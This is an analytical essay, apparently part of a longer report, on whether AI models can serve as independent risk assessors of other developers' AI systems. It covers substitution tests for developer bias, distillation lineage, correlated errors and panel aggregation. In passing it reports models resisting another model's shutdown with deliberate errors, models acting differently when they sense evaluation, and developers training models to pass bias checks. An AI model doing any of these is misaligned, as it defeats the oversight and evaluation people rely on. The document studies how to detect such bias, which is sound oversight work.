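Repeating one dossier can't show whether the result holds for others. Potash separated noise from errors that persist under every wording, and found Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 about equally noisy. Averaging would remove most of GLM's inconsistency, but Gemini also had a clear persistent error that averaging would not remove and that varied from item to item. The shift in a model's answer when its own developer is named could vary in the same way, so it is better to run 20 dossiers five times each than one dossier 100 times.

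Everything except the name must also stay the same. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities for stock returns. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make this inconsistency ten times worse. If the Birch version also mentions Birch's headquarters, the operator can't tell whether the name or the extra detail changed the estimate.

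### Where the method comes from

Programmers have long found errors in software without knowing the right output, by checking whether its outputs for related inputs are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this method to models whose answers people can't verify. When the correct answers to different inputs must be related in a known way, a model whose answers break that relation has made at least one mistake.

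They found such mistakes even in a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board without pawns doesn't affect who is winning, but it occasionally changed the program's evaluation drastically. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

In the forecasting tests, a violation was strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and GPT-4 missed by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of such pairs. Strong violations occurred in 12.5% of cases in the paraphrase test and 58.8% in a test of conditional probabilities. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

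*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ten checks and found that consistent forecasters were often also accurate. On questions from prediction markets, violations of one rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so less consistent models tended to make worse forecasts. But the check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, so a check can reveal errors without being a good guide to accuracy.

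The models in those two studies are old, and newer ones pass the simple checks much more often. In Potash's tests, nearly all the models' answers satisfied basic rules such as the one about opposites. The models failed mainly when they had to infer an unstated fact, such as whether a source was careful, and then reason from it. Within every model, the less consistent answers tended to be further from the truth.

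A subject substitution test works the same way but gives weaker evidence of a mistake. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, so there is a mistake if they don't. Alder's and Birch's systems may differ in risk, so an answer that shifts with the name only suggests a mistake. How strongly it suggests one depends on how well the operator matched the evidence and chose the reference assessors.

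### Does consistency show honesty?

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might one day expose dishonest models, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That assumption is plausible for a long cross-examination, where a liar must keep many invented details straight, but much less so for a change of name, because an assessor can be consistent just by distorting every estimate in the same way.

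If A halves the odds of harm for every AI system, its estimates will be too low under all three names, and the test will find no shift. An assessor that answers 10% to everything would also pass. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about a forecaster that always answers 50%. The operator can catch an assessor that always gives the same answer by including dossiers with clearly worse evidence and checking that the estimates rise, but an assessor that halves all the odds would pass that check too. Changing a developer's name also can't explain why the models in Kauk's study gave such similar estimates of the risk of extinction.

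An assessor may also behave differently if it notices the test. In Betley and colleagues' donation task, telling the models about the evaluation almost eliminated Claude Opus 4.7's bias and reversed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model said so often that it was being evaluated. An operator can mix altered dossiers with routine work to hide the test, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. In Betley and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.8 referred to being evaluated in 5.1% of its full reasoning texts but only 2.6% of the summaries that users normally see.

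A developer that knows about the test can also train its model to pass. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen checks. This improved its results on those checks but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. Similarly, a developer could teach A to ignore the word "Alder" while A still favours any system it recognises by style.

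Newer work shows that training for consistency can help if the training also rewards accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to related questions and revise the answers together. This reduced consistency violations by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the original probabilities to a consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues could reward accuracy because the events in their training data had known outcomes. Catastrophic AI risks have no such outcomes, so a developer that trained on the name test would have little else to optimise.

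Passing is therefore weak evidence that an assessor is unbiased, but failing can still be strong evidence of bias. Suppose half of all assessors are biased toward their own developer, and the test detects 60% of the biased ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. An assessor that fails has a 92% chance of being biased (0.60 / 0.65), and one that passes has a 30% chance (0.40 / 1.35). These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever a test misses many biased assessors and rarely flags unbiased ones.

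False alarms would be more common if A had legitimate knowledge of Alder that B and C lacked. If the test wrongly flagged 20% of unbiased assessors, an assessor that failed would have a 75% chance of being biased. A correct flag shows that A's estimate depends on a name in a way that B's and C's don't, and the size of the shift helps the operator decide whether to correct A's estimates of Alder's systems or leave them out. It doesn't show whether 6% or 10% is closer to the truth, or that A meant to mislead anyone, because a model may be unable to detect what influenced its answer.

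## What makes two AI assessors independent

The subject substitution test and a cross-developer panel both use B and C as outside readers of a dossier about Alder's system. B and C can fill this role only if they have no stake in Alder and don't make the same mistakes as A. Assessors can fail the second condition even when they come from different developers.

Suppose A and B both learned from the same web pages that attackers rarely get past a certain kind of access control. If that is wrong, both will underestimate the risk of Alder's and Birch's systems. B doesn't favour Alder, but its agreement with A adds almost no evidence. Conversely, if Alder trained a second assessor from scratch on different data, its mistakes might differ from A's, but Alder would have decided which answers to reward in both.

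A subject substitution test can reveal that an assessor has a stake in the result, but an assessor's mistake about access controls shows up only when it is tested on questions with known answers or when someone who learned from other sources disagrees.

### Training lineage

Models often make the same mistakes because they share an origin. A model's training lineage is the weights, data and teacher models its developer used to make it. Two lineages can overlap in several ways, some of which are easier for outsiders to see than others.

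| Overlap | How it arises | What an outsider can usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Two companies offer the same model under different names | Little, unless a company admits it |
| Common base | Two developers fine-tune (train further) the same open model | The name of the base, if the developers publish it |
| Common teacher | Two developers train on answers from the same stronger model, a method called distillation | Only what the developers disclose |
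| Shared web data | Both developers train on much of the public internet | That some overlap is almost certain |
| Similar preference training | Both developers reward answers that similar people or guidelines favour | Very little |

Distillation is the hardest to track across companies because a developer needs only the teacher model's answers, not its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so a developer that trains on those answers has a reason not to disclose it.

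### Company names can hide common descent

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models to train R1 and V3.

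The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025. That is hard to reconcile with their list of teacher models, which includes GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

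According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it links to suspected distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture. Better architecture wouldn't rule out distillation, though. Desai and colleagues found that leading models mistake most of Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, which gives the accusation some support.

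Chinese researchers have also described training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had earlier selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 examples for training Qwen2.5-72B. People familiar with the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up, but an operator choosing assessors needs to know whether a distilled model picks up its teacher's judgement along with its skills.

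The problem also exists outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* includes OpenAI's account that Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output. A panel of GPT, Grok, Qwen and Kimi K2 would have four developers, but the last three models may all have been trained partly on output from OpenAI's models.

A model's lineage can also change between versions. One insider told Reuters that Moonshot now distils more from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to access, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. An operator would therefore need to know the lineage of the exact version on the panel.

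Two models' answers sometimes suggest a link that isn't publicly documented. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two closely related Llama models from Meta matched on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models, but models without a common origin seem very unlikely to match so closely.

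### What a student takes from its teacher

Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) tested whether a judge favours models that learned from its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small model on the three sets of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other.

For each pair of students, the preference leakage score is

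score = ½ × [(T₁ − M₁)/M₁ + (T₂ − M₂)/M₂].

T is a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and M is the average of T and the student's win rate when the rival's teacher is the judge. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the rival's teacher, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data, using Mistral 7B students and data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

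| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone tracing lineage, because the preference was almost as strong after an extra generation. The score also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and the researchers found no share small enough to eliminate the effect.

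With both kinds of student, the scores were high when Gemini was one of the two judges, but close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score shows only that two judges disagree in the expected direction, not which of them is biased. Gemini's preferences may have caused most of the result, or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither could favour its own student over the other's.

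Identity blinding probably wouldn't remove this bias. The judges identified their students' writing no better than chance, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The judges seem to have responded to inherited style without recognising its source. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for students of GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

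This evidence all concerns the quality of short answers by models from 2024. It adds a reason to doubt that a Claude assessor is an outsider in a risk assessment of Kimi K3. The same doubt applies to an assessor that learned from Alder's system, if that system wrote part of its own dossier.

Traits can also pass through text with no visible connection to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026),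 so a search for the teacher's exact trait could miss what a student has inherited.

If a lean towards Anthropic could pass in this way, a model distilled from Claude might favour Anthropic even though another company made it, and so share Claude's bias as well as its mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this, and there are reasons to doubt that it happens often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues also did not see the effect when teacher and student had different base models, as is usual when one company distils another's model. Subliminal learning is therefore a bigger concern for assessors that different companies built on the same open model.

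### Separating family preference from quality

A model may favour other models in its family because it is biased or because their answers are good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed how easily the two can be confused when a simple measurement is used. They tested four open model families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers. A family's "support" is the share of its comparisons that it won, with each tie counted as half a win.

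Subtracting a judge's average support for the other three families from its support for its own doesn't separate bias from answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks very biased (16.0 percentage points) and the Yi judge looks neutral (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the strongest, and judges from the other families also favored them. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the Yi judge gave them more support than their quality warranted by treating them equally.

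| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The lifts come from unrounded figures. Qwen and Yi turn out to have the same lift, because the corrected measure compares different judges of the same family's answers. The algebra shows why this works. Write the support from judge j for family c as

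support = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b is the family's quality and g is the extra support that this particular judge gives it. Both are measured from their averages, so the four values of b add up to zero, as do the values of g for each judge and for each family. For a family f, the two measures are then

simple estimate = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

corrected estimate = 4/3 × g(f, f).

The simple estimate includes the family's quality, and it correlated at 0.95 with a standard measure of that quality. The corrected estimate doesn't include quality, because b is the same whoever judges. The same logic applies to comparing A's shift with B's and C's in a subject substitution test.

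The judges' own standards of quality don't fully explain the lift. On the comparisons where two human raters agreed, adjusting for the humans' choice left the effect almost unchanged. Familiarity seems to explain more of it. Judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that the 61% isn't a causal share, since a common factor could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated by the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favour its own family's text without any loyalty to that family.

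The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of pairs. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie, which hides any preference in that pair. The judges are also open models from 2024, which are much less capable than current assessors.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar pattern in image captions. All 12 models they tested favoured their own captions, and models within some families favoured each other's. They suggest that reused components and overlapping training data are the cause.

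### Agreement on wrong answers

An assessor that favors no one can still make the same mistakes as another assessor. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap by counting how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Overall agreement would be a misleading measure, because two very accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

In the set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a second set, of 349 open models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

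The researchers estimated that, among the 349 open models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. In the set of 71 models, which includes many commercial ones, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered far more in that set. The regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement on errors when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

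This is a problem for a panel of the best models from different companies, since such models would be the most likely to fail together. But the test itself may contribute to this pattern. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and a few answers in the official key may be wrong. Where the key is wrong, good models would agree on the right answer and be counted as making the same error. The better the models, the larger the share of their remaining "errors" that would come from a faulty key. This could explain part of the link with accuracy, but probably not the high agreement among weaker models, which make many real mistakes.

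Shared errors also affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for marking other models. This inflated the scores of most models that were less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same developer, because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the marker's own. An AI assessor could likewise approve a flawed safety argument because it would make the same mistake, even if it had no preference for the company that wrote the argument.

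### Forecast errors and the shared outcome

Risk assessors usually give probabilities, so evidence from forecasting is more relevant than evidence from multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0).

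The models' errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. The average barely changed when Spiro excluded 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing about a series of events that each have a 50% chance of happening. For each event, each of them separately flips a coin to decide whether to say 30% or 70%. Their forecasts are completely independent. But when an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and the variance of each forecast is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

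0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

This is higher than Spiro's figure, even though the two forecasters don't influence each other and have no common source. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from equally unpredictable yes-or-no events.

Spiro's data allow a rough correction. From the published accuracy, bias and correlation figures, the errors have an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. The Metaculus community's forecasts for the same questions had a Brier score of 0.084. If that score represents the unpredictability of the events themselves, subtracting it from both numbers leaves a correlation of

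(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.162 − 0.084) ≈ 0.5.

The corrected figure would be higher if the community made avoidable mistakes, and lower if it had useful information that the models lacked. A correlation of 0.5 would still be substantial, and three assessors correlated at that level would be equivalent to clearly fewer than three independent ones.

Spiro also looked at where the errors came from. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users and the models overestimated the probability of events on similar topics (r = 0.87), and both were about 25 percentage points too high on technology questions. This would make sense if the models had learned human mistakes from human writing. But the comparison covers only five topics, with 16 technology questions, and it has the same flaw as the main result: if unusually few of those 16 events happened, every reasonable forecaster would seem to have overestimated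 them.

### Common sources or common insight?

AI models agree especially closely about AI risk. In Kauk's study, models from 33 developers gave estimates of existential risk with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 points among AI researchers.

Part of that difference comes from averaging, because each model's estimate is the mean of five runs while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points for single model answers, which is still only about a quarter of the researchers' spread. Newer models agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released since March 5, 2026, compared with 5.5 for those released earlier.

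The models may agree because they were trained on the same text. The question comes word for word from a published survey, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train models to give measured answers, which may make them less likely to answer either 0% or 70%.

They could instead agree because they reached the same correct conclusion. Kauk found two patterns that simple copying doesn't obviously explain. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Models that reasoned for longer also gave a higher upper limit for the risk, without changing their best estimate. But more capable models may have memorized different publications, and longer reasoning may bring up more ways the estimate could be wrong.

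Common sources seem to explain the models' close agreement better than insight does. Insight produces close agreement when the evidence is strong, as it is for the date of the next eclipse. The evidence about human extinction is thin, and well-informed people disagree widely about it. When hundreds of models agree closely on such a question, they have probably started from similar numbers.

Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from the training data. An operator can't retrain the models, but could ask them about fictional technologies that have no published estimates. Close agreement would be evidence against simple copying, although the models could still share a general assumption, such as that disasters are rare. Likewise, A, B and C can't have been trained on a risk estimate for Alder's new system, but they may all use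 the same rule of thumb about how often such systems fail.

### Do all AI assessors have an interest in common?

If all AI models shared a leniency toward AI, no choice of models would remove it from a panel, even if the panel included one from every developer. Researchers could in principle test whether such a leniency exists.

Two studies are often relevant to this worry. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models tended to prefer products, papers and films described by a language model, and did so more than people. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models from several developers sometimes resisted the shutdown of another model, for example by making deliberate errors or disabling the shutdown mechanism.

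Neither result shows that models protect AI as a group when they estimate risk. A model may prefer AI-written text because it finds the text predictable, as the judges in Awuni and colleagues' study did with text from their own family. Resisting another model's shutdown is closer to favouring AI, but models did this in constructed scenarios, where they could have been following a familiar kind of story or avoiding destructive actions in general. To distinguish these explanations from favouritism, an experimenter would have to check whether the model protects an ordinary program just as readily.

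Some evidence counts against the idea that models are loyal to AI in general. In Kauk's study, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of their answers, even though they could have chosen malicious people, careless organisations or competition between companies, any of which would have put more of the blame on humans. In Migliarini and colleagues' upgrade scenarios, many models argued for whichever AI system they were playing and against another AI system.

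Models from different developers might share a stronger common interest. Strict rules after a serious incident might restrict every developer's models, so all the models might seem to gain from low risk estimates. More capable models might also learn to coordinate their answers. Both possibilities are speculative, and no experiment has shown that either affects a risk estimate.

Agreement within an all-AI panel can't establish whether its members are independent, and many human experts who might serve as a comparison will have read the same published estimates as the models.

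## Combining the judgements of several developers' models

A panel can weaken the effect of A's tie to Alder without hiding Alder's name. How well this works depends on which errors the assessors have in common. To keep the errors apart, we can write each assessor's estimate as a sum:

estimate = true risk + shared bias + own-developer bias + noise.

The shared bias is the same for every panel member. Own-developer bias is zero for an assessor with no tie to the subject. Noise is everything else, including variation between runs and mistakes about a particular dossier, and it averages to zero over many dossiers.

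In the substitution test, A estimated a 6% risk when the dossier named Alder, while B and C estimated 9%. Suppose the true risk is 15% and the noise is zero. The shared bias is then −6 percentage points, and A has an additional own-developer bias of −3 points. Adding the terms in log-odds would be better for very small risks, but percentage points are easier to follow here.

### What each method removes

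| Method | Result | Own-developer bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average A, B and C | 8% | Falls from 3 points to 1 | Falls |
| Take the median | 9% | Has a limited effect, however large it is | Falls, usually a little less |
| Recuse A and average B and C | 9% | Disappears | Falls less, because only two estimates remain |
| Correct A by its measured shift, then average all three | 9% | Disappears if the measurement is right | Falls, but the measurement adds some of its own |

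None of the four methods changes the shared bias. Every estimate contains the full −6 points, so any weighted average whose weights add up to 1 contains them too. B and C would also both estimate 9% if the true risk were 9% and they had no bias, so the operator can't tell the two cases apart from the three estimates.

Correction raises A's estimate from 6% to 9% by reversing the own-developer shift found in the substitution test. Unlike recusal, it keeps A's assessment of the dossier. For example, if A had detected a weakness that B and C did not, and had estimated 12% with Birch's name on the dossier, its corrected estimate for Alder would be about 11%. However, a shift measured on old dossiers may not apply to a new one.

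The median protects the panel from an extreme estimate. If A had answered 0%, the average would have dropped to 6% and the median would have stayed at 9%. The median protects less against a moderate lean than the table suggests. When A nearly always gives the lowest estimate, the median is nearly always the lower of B's and C's. If their noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lower of the two is too low by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. If σ is 2 points, that is 1.1 points, about as much as A's lean lowers the average.

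Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, compared averages and medians by deliberately spoiling some of the judges' scores. Thirteen open models scored chatbot answers on several qualities, so the researchers used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single number, this is the ordinary median. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, one three-judge panel had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average, on a scale from 0 to 4. With no spoiled scores, the median's error was at most 6.4% larger than the average's. When they added imprecise but unbiased errors, the average did slightly better.

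The study's mathematical guarantee requires that fewer than half the judges are corrupted. A shared bias affects all of them, so taking the median cannot remove it. The study's software also recorded unreadable answers as zeros, and on one dataset the smallest model's answers were unreadable 33% of the time. An operator who similarly recorded refusals as a risk of 0% would make every system look safer.

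### The effective number of assessors

Averaging reduces noise most when the assessors' noise is independent. Suppose k assessors have noise with the same variance σ², and the noise of every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of n independent assessors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of assessors,

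n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

The corrected r for the three forecasting models in Spiro's data is roughly 0.5. At r = 0.5, three assessors are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. The limit is 1/r, or 2, however many assessors are added.

The formula ignores shared bias. A correlation shows whether errors rise and fall together from one dossier to the next, so a constant −6 points in every estimate leaves it unchanged. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, accordingly split a panel's squared error into two parts, the square of its average error and the variation around that average. In the terms used here,

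expected squared error = (shared bias + average own-developer bias)² + σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

With σ at 2 points and r at 0.5, the Alder example gives these values:

| Panel | Squared bias | Variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 49 | 2.7 | 7.2 points |
| B and C | 36 | 3.0 | 6.2 points |
| 100 assessors with no tie to Alder | 36 | 2.0 | 6.2 points |

Adding 98 more assessors to B and C barely helps, because almost all the remaining error is shared bias.

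### When to leave an assessor out

Recusal adds a little noise but reduces bias. If there were no shared bias, leaving A out of the panel of three would reduce the expected squared error whenever A's lean was larger than σ√(1.5 × (1 − r)). In the example, this threshold is 1.7 points and A's lean is 3. The threshold falls as r rises, because A's estimate then adds little information beyond B's and C's. The case for recusal is stronger if a shared bias runs in the same direction as A's lean, and weaker if it runs in the opposite direction, since A's lean would then happen to cancel part of the shared error.

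The operator rarely knows these quantities. Recusal has a practical advantage because the operator only needs to know that Alder made A. Correction requires a measurement, and Alder could train A to pass the test that provides it.

Leaving out only the developer's own model may not be enough, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes this objection to public leaderboards that treat dropping the judge model from the ranking as a complete fix, because a judge may also favour models that resemble it. If Birch had trained B on A's answers, B would be a doubtful replacement for A, so a recusal rule should cover training lineage as well as ownership.

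### Do panels beat single judges?

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of smaller models from different developers as judges. Researchers had already combined several large models to reduce bias, but most evaluations still relied on a single large model such as GPT-4. The team, from the AI company Cohere, combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's own Command R. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also did better than each of its members on two of the sets and came just behind Haiku on the third.

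Some of GPT-4's weakness came from the prompt. On one set, telling it not to overthink raised its agreement with the humans (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with 0.76 for the panel. The evidence on bias is more relevant here. On one set of multi-step questions, each model that also served as a judge graded its own answers more generously, relative to the human graders, than any other judge did. The gap between the panel's scores and the human graders' scores varied less across the tested models (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5). The panel's judges still graded their own answers, so the panel diluted their bias but did not remove it.

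*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) is much less encouraging. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)).

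Kohli then simulated judges who made mistakes as often as the real ones, at each level of difficulty, but made them independently.

| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
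| Choosing the better of two replies | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. One method estimated each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes, and another gave more weight to judges that had been accurate on other items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. On the first set, all nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 items, so no weighting of their votes could have corrected those items.

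Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number slightly, to 1.9.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *SynthAVE*, although their panel was hardly more independent. Their judges checked whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported a stated fact, such as a laptop stand's colour. Seven models, each with three different prompts, gave 21 votes per listing. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the 21 votes equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority was still right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single combination of model and prompt.

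The comparison overstates the panel's advantage. A program generated each listing with an intended label, and the researchers accepted that label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it. This happened for 89% of listings. An audit of 400 of these suggests that the accepted labels are wrong for about 2.1% of all listings, and the comparison counts the panel as correct on every one of them. The panel's true accuracy is therefore nearer 93%. To match it, the best single judge would have to be right on roughly three quarters of the listings where the panel and the label were both wrong. That is possible but not very likely, so the panel probably did beat its best member, by less than three points.

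Both studies mostly used models that are now old. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On general comparisons of chatbot replies, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On comparisons from a dataset made for safety training, the models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

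### Choosing judges without an answer key

The panels in Kohli's study and in SynthAVE had almost the same error correlation, so the effective number can't explain why the first panel didn't clearly beat its best member and the second did. A majority beats the best judge only if it is right more often than that judge on the items where the two differ. In three of Kohli's four tasks, weaker judges often made the same mistake and outvoted the best one. In the product task, they more often corrected the best judge's mistakes. An operator can't tell from the average correlation alone which of these will happen.

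How much a panel helps also depends on which single judge it is compared with. On Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a judge picked at random. Kohli could identify the best judge only because the answers were available, and the best judge changed from Qwen3-32B on the first set to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Verga and colleagues also found that no judge was best everywhere.

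Nobody knows the correct probability that Alder's new system will cause a catastrophe, so an operator who relies on a single assessor must choose it by its performance on other tasks, its reputation or its price. If Alder makes the choice, it may also prefer an assessor whose estimates tend to be low. A panel will often do worse than whichever assessor turns out to be best, but it protects against choosing a poor assessor or making the choice for a bad reason.

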